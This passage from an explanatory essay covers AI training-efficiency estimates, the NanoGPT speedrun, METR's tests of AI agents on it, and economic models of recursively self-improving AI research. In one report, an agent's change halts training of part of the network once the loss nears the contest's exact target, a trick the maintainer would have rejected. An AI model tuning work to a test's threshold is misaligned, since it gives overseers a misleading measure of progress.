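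This is far below the 2025 guess of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that better methods were cutting the compute needed by a factor of about four each year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes of 2 times and occasionally of 10 times. Even by his account, the rare large gains matter a great deal, since about 13 successive gains of 1.2 times are needed to equal one of 10 times.

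Byrnes suspects that such figures count some progress twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys more chips, and communication between them cuts this to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company sees a 1.5-fold improvement in method. An outsider sees more compute, used 60% of the time as before, so multiplying the company's gain by the growth in compute would count the engineers' work twice.

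A reader of the essay collected data that fits this account. Large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical capacity, with no steady rise. Engineers did a lot of work over those years, but much of it went into keeping larger systems from becoming less efficient.

The same reader listed more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may give a twofold gain by itself. One of the researchers replied that many of these came after 2023, when their study ends. The list weakens the claim that little has happened since 2018, but the ablations give reason to expect that the combined gain would be well below the product of the individual gains.

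As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, about a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that this could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. He guessed these factors to fit the total, and others would fit equally well. They do show that costs could fall 600-fold without any single large invention after the Transformer.

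### How fast methods improve each year

Current estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from less than 2 to 10 or more.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes in small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods at growing budgets, compared with LSTMs, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
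| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including after pretraining | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges mean different things. Patel and Han's range reflects only random variation in their results. Gundlach and colleagues' range comes from converting their totals of 485 and 35,860 into yearly rates, and it omits other sources of error. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gives an 80% probability that the answer lies within Epoch AI's range.

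*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first uses Llama models of different sizes but the same generation to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The paper then estimates that capability at constant compute rose by 0.297 units a year. That yearly gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

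This calculation depends heavily on the first step. The yearly gain is about 4 with the slope for Llama 2 and about 20 with the flatter slope for Llama 3.1. With a flatter slope, compute appears to contribute less, so better methods have to account for more of the same progress. The calculation also assumes that the gain is equal at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

A simpler approach is to find models with similar scores and measure how quickly the compute used to train them falls. Epoch AI cites a median estimate of a 16-fold fall per year from work of this kind, but a few unusual models can distort the estimate badly. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a more than 200-million-fold fall.

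Differences between companies can also bias the statistical estimates, which usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the best developers also tend to have more or less compute than others, the fit will misattribute gains between methods and compute. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that, because of this bias, the true yearly rate could be as much as nine times lower than the estimate in one of Ho's own papers.

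Ho calls the evidence shoddy but still thinks a severalfold efficiency gain each year is likely, because different approaches are all consistent with it. He also checks his figure by comparing GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. A tenfold gain each year would mean that DeepSeek's methods were about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two architectures are too similar to plausibly explain that gain alone, so he concludes that better data and scale-dependent gains must both have contributed.

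According to Epoch AI, scale-dependence alone can't explain the most recent progress, because capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data and the training that follows pretraining are more likely causes. In that later stage, the move to reasoning models contributed roughly a factor of ten. Companies publish too little about the compute they use there for outsiders to measure a trend yet, and the guess of 10 a year depends partly on this unpublished information.

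## How small improvements add up in a public training contest

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows on a small scale how much individual changes to a training method help, information that AI companies seldom publish. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, which are common in AI data centres, and the fastest run wins. Contestants may change the network, the optimiser or the software, but not the source of the text. The code for every record is public in a repository called *modded-nanogpt*, so contestants can build on the current record.

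Identical code can take slightly longer on one machine than on another, so a contestant first reruns the current record on their own machine. In an example from METR's July 2026 study of the contest, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's rerun took 86.74 and their new version took 86.22. The maintainer checked the 0.52-second difference, a 0.6% improvement, and subtracted it from the official record, which became 85.58 seconds.

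### Seventy-seven records in 22 months

In April 2026, METR published an analysis of every record up to that March. It found that 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. If every record had helped equally, the gain *g* from each would be:

(1 + g)^77 = 31, so g ≈ 4.6%

Most of the total comes from compounding. Adding 77 gains of 4.6% together, without compounding, would make training only 4.5 times as fast.

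METR used an AI coding tool to help grade each record by how hard its idea was to find. Shallow ideas included upgrading a library or changing a single setting, and moderate ones took some expertise to adapt. Together, the shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times as fast. Deep ideas and breakthroughs accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

| Origin | Example | Combined speed-up |
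|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a faster program for part of the network | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | Shortcuts between layers, borrowed from a network called U-Net | 3.0 |
| Invented in the contest | Muon, a new optimiser | 1.6 |

These figures are good evidence for premise 3, because most of the speed-up came from modest changes by many people. But the contest keeps the model size and target loss fixed, so it can't measure scale-dependent improvements like the one the Transformer brought.

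A 31-fold speed-up in 22 months works out to about 6.6-fold a year, which is much faster than most estimates for the field as a whole. Much of the difference arises because nearly all of the first 20 records applied techniques that researchers had already published, so contestants were catching up with the field. METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, that measure progress from the original 2019 GPT-2 instead. In both, the gain in compute efficiency is about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, close to what Patel and Han found in their small models.

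### Muon, from idea to standard tool

A layer's parameters form a matrix, and so does each adjustment an optimiser makes to them. With the usual optimisers, a few directions dominate the adjustment, so the model learns little in the others. The Muon optimiser makes the adjustment about equally strong in every direction.

The exact way of doing this is too slow, so Muon uses an approximation that needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very quickly. If *x* is the adjustment's strength in some direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, each step of the approximation changes it as follows:

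x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Five steps turn strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 into 0.68, 0.71 and 0.70. The weakest direction started 90 times weaker than the strongest and ends up about equal to it. In the speedrun, these steps add less than 1% to the training compute.

Most of the components already existed. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had recommended this kind of approximation for an older optimiser called Shampoo. Keller Jordan, who created the speedrun, combined it with momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each adjustment into the next. Other people then improved the result. One found that it worked better when applied separately to three matrices that most programs store as one, and two others independently found the same way to do the calculation with less compute.

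The third record came in October 2024, when replacing the standard optimiser, AdamW, with Muon made training about 1.35 times as fast. New optimisers often look good in papers because researchers have not tuned the old one properly. The contest is a harder test. Each step with AdamW takes less time, so anyone who could get the same results from it would have set a record by switching back. Seven different people set the next 12 records, all using Muon.

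Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, now includes the optimiser and offers three rules for scaling Muon's adjustments. One is Jordan's original, one comes from Bernstein, and one comes from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K2. Moonshot's rule lets developers reuse settings they have tuned for AdamW.

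Muon probably accounts for about half or more of the 1.6-fold speed-up from inventions, measured on a logarithmic scale. Overall progress was much less concentrated in a single improvement because contestants also borrowed so much.

### A borrowed library and a late invention

The twelfth record, in November 2024, saved an even larger share of the time than Muon did. It changed how the model handles attention, the part of a Transformer that uses information from earlier tokens. The developers of PyTorch had just released FlexAttention, a tool for running different patterns of attention efficiently. A contestant switched the model to it and cut the training time by about 30%, to five minutes. METR notes that FlexAttention is sophisticated, but that the contestant's work consisted mostly of switching to it. METR's "shallow" and "imported" labels therefore leave out the harder work of developing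 FlexAttention, which took place outside the contest.

Contestants later replaced FlexAttention with Flash Attention 3, which saved about three seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a leading contestant. The account lists 16 changes from the second half of 2025, with rough estimates of how much time each saved. Together they saved about 28 seconds, and none saved more than about four. One changed the number of a certain kind of small parameter from 64 to 56 or 72, which saved 1.5 seconds. The author suspects that this has to do with how the chips read memory, but nobody is sure.

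An amateur who had spent about six months looking at language models in his free time wrote the account. He advises other contestants to test many plausible ideas quickly rather than spend long predicting which will work.

The inventor of Record 58, set at the end of 2025, told METR that he had spent about three days of his Christmas break trying some 30 ideas, most of which failed. The one that worked was Paired Head Attention, which makes the model's attention heads (units that each draw information from earlier text in a different way) work in pairs. He spent about eight hours adjusting it and a few more checking that the improvement wasn't just luck. It saved 3.1%, and METR found no clear precedent for it. Even so, it changed only one part of a program that dozens of other people had already improved.

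### Recombination and simultaneous invention

The economist W. Brian Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies combine existing ones and can become components of later ones. Muon fits this description well. It combined an old approximation with standard momentum, and contestants have since replaced the approximation with a more accurate one.

If inventions are combinations of what is already available, several people should often arrive at the same one. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus and the telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the norm. In his view, many discoveries appear to have only one discoverer because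 other researchers drop the problem once someone publishes. The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a similar case about famous patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). This matters for the incremental argument because a group with a secret invention would soon lose its lead if others were about to find the same thing.

Critics doubt that the historical cases are as similar as they look. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that lists of simultaneous inventions often put quite different inventions under one name. John Howells and Ron Katznelson have disputed Lemley's account of several of his main examples. Such lists also can't show how common simultaneous invention is, because they leave out inventions that only one person made.

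Muon's history gives some support to both sides. David Carlson and colleagues equalised the strength of adjustments in a similar way in 2015, as did Mark Tuddenham and colleagues in 2022. Muon's developers learned of the 2015 work only later. Several people therefore had the central idea, but the first two attempts had little influence. Both used a slower calculation than Muon, and the 2022 version lost to a well-tuned older optimiser. Muon also applied momentum at a different point, which made it work better. A company that found these details first and kept them secret could have had a lead for years, even though the basic idea had already been published.

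The contest is poor evidence of how often people invent the same thing independently. Once a record is public, everyone else builds on it, so nobody learns who else would soon have had the same idea.

### Does each gain cost more than the last?

METR's July 2026 study covers 82 records, up to April 2026, and estimates how much human work they took. METR interviewed two contributors about six of their records.

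| Record | How the contributor found it | Time saved | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Studied the model's behaviour, with many failed ideas | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | Applied a published method and tuned it | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | Made a one-line change based on a paper | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | Read widely about batch size, then ran many tests | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | Reworked an old idea | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
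| 58 | Tried about 30 ideas | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

Together, these records took 142 hours of work and saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. The estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records in the table, so METR scaled them up to 16. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in labour.

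Each improvement took roughly the same effort to find while contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. Both contributors agreed that improvements had not become quicker or slower to find. Good ideas were getting scarcer, but their tools and intuition were improving. METR was surprised by this and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

Returns in the contest diminished sharply when contestants had used up most of the published techniques, then stopped diminishing for at least a year. Before about record 19, a 1% improvement cost only around $200. Importing a known technique took about two hours per 1% improvement, while inventing a new one took roughly eight times as long.

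The gain per record fell at the same point. METR's totals imply that the first 18 improvements averaged about 16% each and the next 63 about 1.3%, so the overall average of 4.6% is not typical of either period. METR finds no further decline after record 19, but a power law fitted to the record times does show a decline, with training time falling in proportion to n^(−0.53), where *n* is the record number. That would make the 20th record worth about 2.7% and the 80th about 0.7%. It is hard to tell which account is right because individual gains in this period ranged from 0.3% to nearly 8%. Even if the gains are getting smaller, a 1% improvement need not take more work, since each smaller gain may take less; one contributor's last record took him about ten minutes.

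The dollar figures could easily be too low. One of the two contributors also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the records in the table took on average. METR's figures also leave out the work behind the papers that contestants borrowed from and the work of people who tried but never set a record. METR is somewhat reassured that ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speed-up, which suggests that few other people could have contributed much. But that is weak evidence about failed attempts, because people who never succeeded are not among the 38.

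Progress can be uneven over time even if each improvement takes the same number of hours. The record stayed close to three minutes from January to July 2025, and some observers thought the contest had run out of improvements. Over the next three months, the record fell by 20%.

### What AI agents have added

AI agents, programs that can write code and run experiments with little supervision, share the credit with a human for four of the first 77 records. One agent made the loss calculation more efficient. Another, called Station, found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which human contestants had missed. METR considers none of the four ideas deep, but says the same of most of the recent human records. The teams behind the agents have not disclosed how many attempts failed, how much computing they used or how much the humans helped.

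METR ran six models on the contest itself, allowing each to spend up to $10,000 over five days. It measured an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human contestants would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the humans only below that budget.

Agents may have memorized the answers to an old contest. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) deliberately tests agents on reproducing known records, in 19 tasks with optional hints, as a first step towards original research. METR wanted new improvements instead. When it started agents from record 12, one wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", so METR moved the starting point to record 78, which was recent enough that none of the models seemed to have memorized the improvements that followed.

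Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have made the program about 4% faster. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, vanished when METR repeated the tests.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models. He particularly liked a faster way of loading the text, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would do little for other models. He would have rejected some because they depended too closely on the contest's exact target loss. One of these stopped training part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target.

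The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR thinks its agents used compute inefficiently, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR ignored compute costs for the human contestants, who mostly tested their ideas on a single chip.

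Agents have done better in another track of the contest, where contestants can change only the optimiser and a few related settings, and the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The human record was 2,990 steps and the better agent reached 2,930, an improvement of 60 steps, or 2%. It saved about 20 of those steps by removing harmful parts of its own recipe.

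The agents relied heavily on people. Their best recipes used optimiser variants that human contestants had just published, and staff at Prime Intellect stepped in about 100 times. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

In August 2026, a larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, gave 18 models the same starting point of 3,290 steps and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, while the best human claim was 2,600. Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 and GPT-5.5 only 3,234, so METR's results for those two models probably understate what the best agents could do by then. Small differences between models mean little because two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after a day.

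Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best ones experimented more carefully. They repeated tests with unclear results, retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful alone but helped in combination.

Ogburn and Thomas would have expected inventors with the same knowledge to have such similar ideas. But the models are much less independent than the people on their list, because developers train them on largely the same published research. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence that these improvements were inevitable.

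BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that a system built by the company Recursive cut the main-track record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, about 3%. This is the company's own claim. The improvement is similar in size to the gain from a good human record, and it fits the pattern of agents adding further small improvements.

### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

The contest rewards any change that makes one small model train faster, and some of those changes can't be much use elsewhere. Changing 64 small parameters to 56, for example, probably helps only because of how this particular program runs on eight chips. METR warns that what works in a model with 124 million parameters may be very different from what matters in one with more than 100 billion.

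Muon is the best test so far because so many researchers have tried it on larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared it with AdamW and nine other optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately for a fair comparison. Muon and similar optimisers trained the smallest models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but the largest only about 1.1 times as fast. The Transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale.

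If the decline continued, Muon would be worth very little to a frontier developer. But the largest model in the comparison was hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2, whose developers chose Muon. They had a strong financial reason to check that it helped, and they had changed how Muon scales its adjustments. The gain in large models is therefore probably real but smaller than the contest suggests.

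## The cost of finding the next improvement

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a 1% improvement took people roughly the same amount of work even as training became twice as fast. Economists study how that cost changes by treating invention as a kind of production, in which research effort goes in and better technology comes out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies a standard model of this kind to AI. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995:

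rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the efficiency of current methods, which doubles when the compute needed for a given level of capability halves. *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The rate of improvement is how much *A* rises in a year. The formula omits a constant that only sets the units.

The exponent λ measures the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that percentage growth is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). If β is positive, a constant number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year.

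Suppose that λ is 1 and that a fixed group of researchers takes one year to double efficiency for the first time. The table shows how long the next doublings take.

| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Researchers needed to finish the fourth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | The same number |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 times as many |
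| 1 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 8 times as many |
| 3.1 | 8.6 years | 74 years | 630 years | 630 times as many |

The steady cost in the speedrun corresponds to a β near 0, at least over that short range. If researchers also got in each other's way, with a λ of 0.5, the eightfold increase in the third row would become 64-fold.

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*. In steady growth, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of research effort, so with an *r* of 0.5, effort must double twice for efficiency to double once.

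### Evidence from the economy and from software

Bloom, Jones and colleagues gathered evidence from many industries for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one, and found that the number was rising substantially while productivity was falling sharply. The regular doubling of computer chip density, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated an *r* of about 0.32, so each time the economy's productivity doubles, maintaining its growth rate takes nearly nine times the research effort.

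Despite an intense debate, Clancy's review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement about what such data show. The cause is less certain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the US data and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart.

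Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for five kinds of software. The last column of the table gives the increase in research effort needed to keep up the pace after each doubling of efficiency.

| Software | Estimate of *r* | Approximate 90% range | Extra effort per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.6 times |
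| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.5 times |
| SAT solving | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 1.2 times |

Ideas appear to get harder to find in software too, but much more slowly than in the wider economy. The Stockfish estimate is by far the best, because it uses 255 measurements of progress. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate and a count of people publishing on the subject. They guessed the rate for SAT solving from a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and an assumption that hardware had doubled in speed every two years.

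Too simple a method can give misleading results even with good data. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its research effort 23%, so dividing one by the other gives an *r* of 2.4, about three times the careful estimate of 0.83. The measure of effort here is the number of tests on Fishtest, so the 0.83 may reflect the return to running experiments more than the return to hiring people.

### Researchers and experiments

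An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If research needs both people and compute, progress depends on how well one can substitute for the other.

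Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a formula that combines research compute *K* and labour *L* into a single measure of effort. If the two have equal weight, it is:

effort = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

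| Labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

With complements, even unlimited labour can't raise effort above 2, because researchers run out of experiments.

This matters most if AI takes over the work of human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress speeds up indefinitely whenever *r* is above 1. In the borderline case between substitutes and complements, the requirement is stricter, because only labour's share of the effort grows. If they are complements, progress speeds up only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

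One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is above 1 if a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use more than 1% more compute per employee.

A second version of the estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers need to test ideas in models close in size to the largest ones. If a company has ten times the research compute but its largest models also take ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these tests than before.

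| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two versions of the estimate disagree because one uses the price of compute, which fell, and the other uses the cost of near-frontier experiments, which rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they were substituting compute for labour if compute was getting cheaper, but that they had to spend more if each useful experiment was getting more expensive.

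Neither version is convincing. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer, but it changed completely. The raw-compute estimate also falls below 1 with a different method for prices, although Whitfill and Wu describe that result as qualitatively similar. The experiments version gives steadier results, but its data are very poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. With these problems and only 27 observations, the study leaves the question open.

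### Whether small experiments are enough

The compute bottleneck would be much less serious if researchers could find important ideas by experimenting on small models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) argues that they often could. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before running an experiment, choose more informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. Some work, such as finding better prompts, needs little compute.

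Eth and Davidson add that better methods let experiments use less compute. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that level. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that the same methods would also make the largest models more powerful, so the laptop experiment would be as far from the frontier as before. They allow for small tests that substitute for large ones. But if a test at a thousandth of the scale is always good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments, and with plentiful labour it eventually uses those up too. To remove the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep extending how far they can extrapolate from small tests.

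Predicting how one method will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting which of two will perform better. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, while Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank, so a single small test could underrate the Transformer and overrate Muon. Tests at several sizes can reveal such a trend, but the gain at frontier scale remains very uncertain. Small experiments may therefore identify promising ideas without reliably showing how much they would help at that scale.

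If compute stopped growing, there might be fewer ideas to find. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale, which they could no longer do with fixed compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* more hopefully suggests that researchers found methods suited to large training runs because companies kept building larger ones. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do, though nobody knows how many such methods remain.

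### A rapid rise made of small steps

AI that does AI research could let small inventions add up to rapid progress. Every gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find the next gain sooner. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The example starts with one researcher, and the number doubles whenever efficiency doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last in one scenario, and one and a half times as many in the other.

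| Doubling | Papers needed (×3) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both scenarios. Progress slows down if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as many papers as the last, and speeds up if it takes less than twice as many. Exactly twice as many corresponds to an *r* of 1. In the faster scenario, the doubling times add up to eight months, by which point efficiency would be infinite. A real system would reach physical limits first, but those could be very far away.

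This is a serious objection to the incremental argument because every paper in the example is equally small. Premise 3 could be true throughout, apart from the claim that inventions come from many people, and efficiency could still rise extremely fast. Even in the slowing case, with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year. With an *r* of 3 and the same first doubling time, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and 8 days.

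To estimate the real *r*, Eth and Davidson started from figures for software like those in the table above, including 1.4 for computer vision. They raised these to a best guess of 1 to 4 because developers also make models cheaper to run, improve them after training and give them new abilities. They then lowered that range to between 0.5 and 2 because growing compute had helped past researchers. They conclude that accelerating progress is fairly likely, though far from certain.

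Training each new model takes months, which could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. For example, if methods became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* is more cautious about the same kind of evidence. It gives the most weight to Stockfish, whose *r* is slightly below 1. It also notes that software and hardware have historically improved together, so software progress might slow considerably if hardware stopped improving.

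### A threshold for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) asks whether AI's present contribution to research is large enough for progress to accelerate by itself, with no growth in people or compute. It traces every route by which better methods help researchers find further improvements. Each route has a strength, which is the product of the elasticities along it. In the basic model there are two routes, and progress accelerates if their sum exceeds 1:

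direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

In the Jones equation, a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of improvement by (1 − β)%. It also raises the rate indirectly, because more efficient methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. Suppose β is 0.6, so the direct effect is 0.4. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows over time. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability raised the rate of improvement by 1.5%, the total would be 1.15 and percentage growth would accelerate.

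To use real data, the paper rearranges the condition into three factors and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index:

return to research × extra research productivity per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

The paper sets the return to research, *r*, at 1, because both efficiency and research effort appear to have grown about threefold a year. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of index points that go with a 2.7-fold increase in training compute, assuming better methods help as much as more compute. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional index point made research about 15% more productive.

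The paper's estimate of the actual figure is about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln(4)/16, or 0.087 per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly 12-fold gain.

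An average can hide a recent increase, and according to the paper, the figure should be rising. If productivity had doubled over the last five of those points, the recent figure would be about 14%, just below the threshold.

The threshold could be far from 15% if research effort still grows threefold a year but efficiency grows at one of the other rates researchers have estimated.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
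|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 0.41 | 37% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the fastest rate, 9% would already be enough. The index has risen fairly steadily so far, which is some evidence against that reading, but the calculation is too uncertain to show how close AI is to the threshold.

### What the laboratories report

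The companies' own figures for 2026 all point to a growing role for AI in research. They are self-reported, and outsiders have not verified them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several:

- Researchers at Anthropic estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, according to the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
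- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat humans 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had won 50% of the time.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures directly measures research progress. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without finding eight times as many useful ideas. OpenAI's share must have started below 1% to grow 100-fold, so the increase partly reflects a very low starting point. Still, the increase shows that the company now considers AI coding worth far more of its scarce compute.

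The fourfold gain matters most because the 9% estimate depends on it, and according to the paper it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 index points would be only 2% to 4% per point. People can also misjudge their own productivity, and an earlier study of experienced software developers found that AI slowed them down. Even an accurate figure for people's work would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because experiments don't run any faster.

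### Why the two analyses differ

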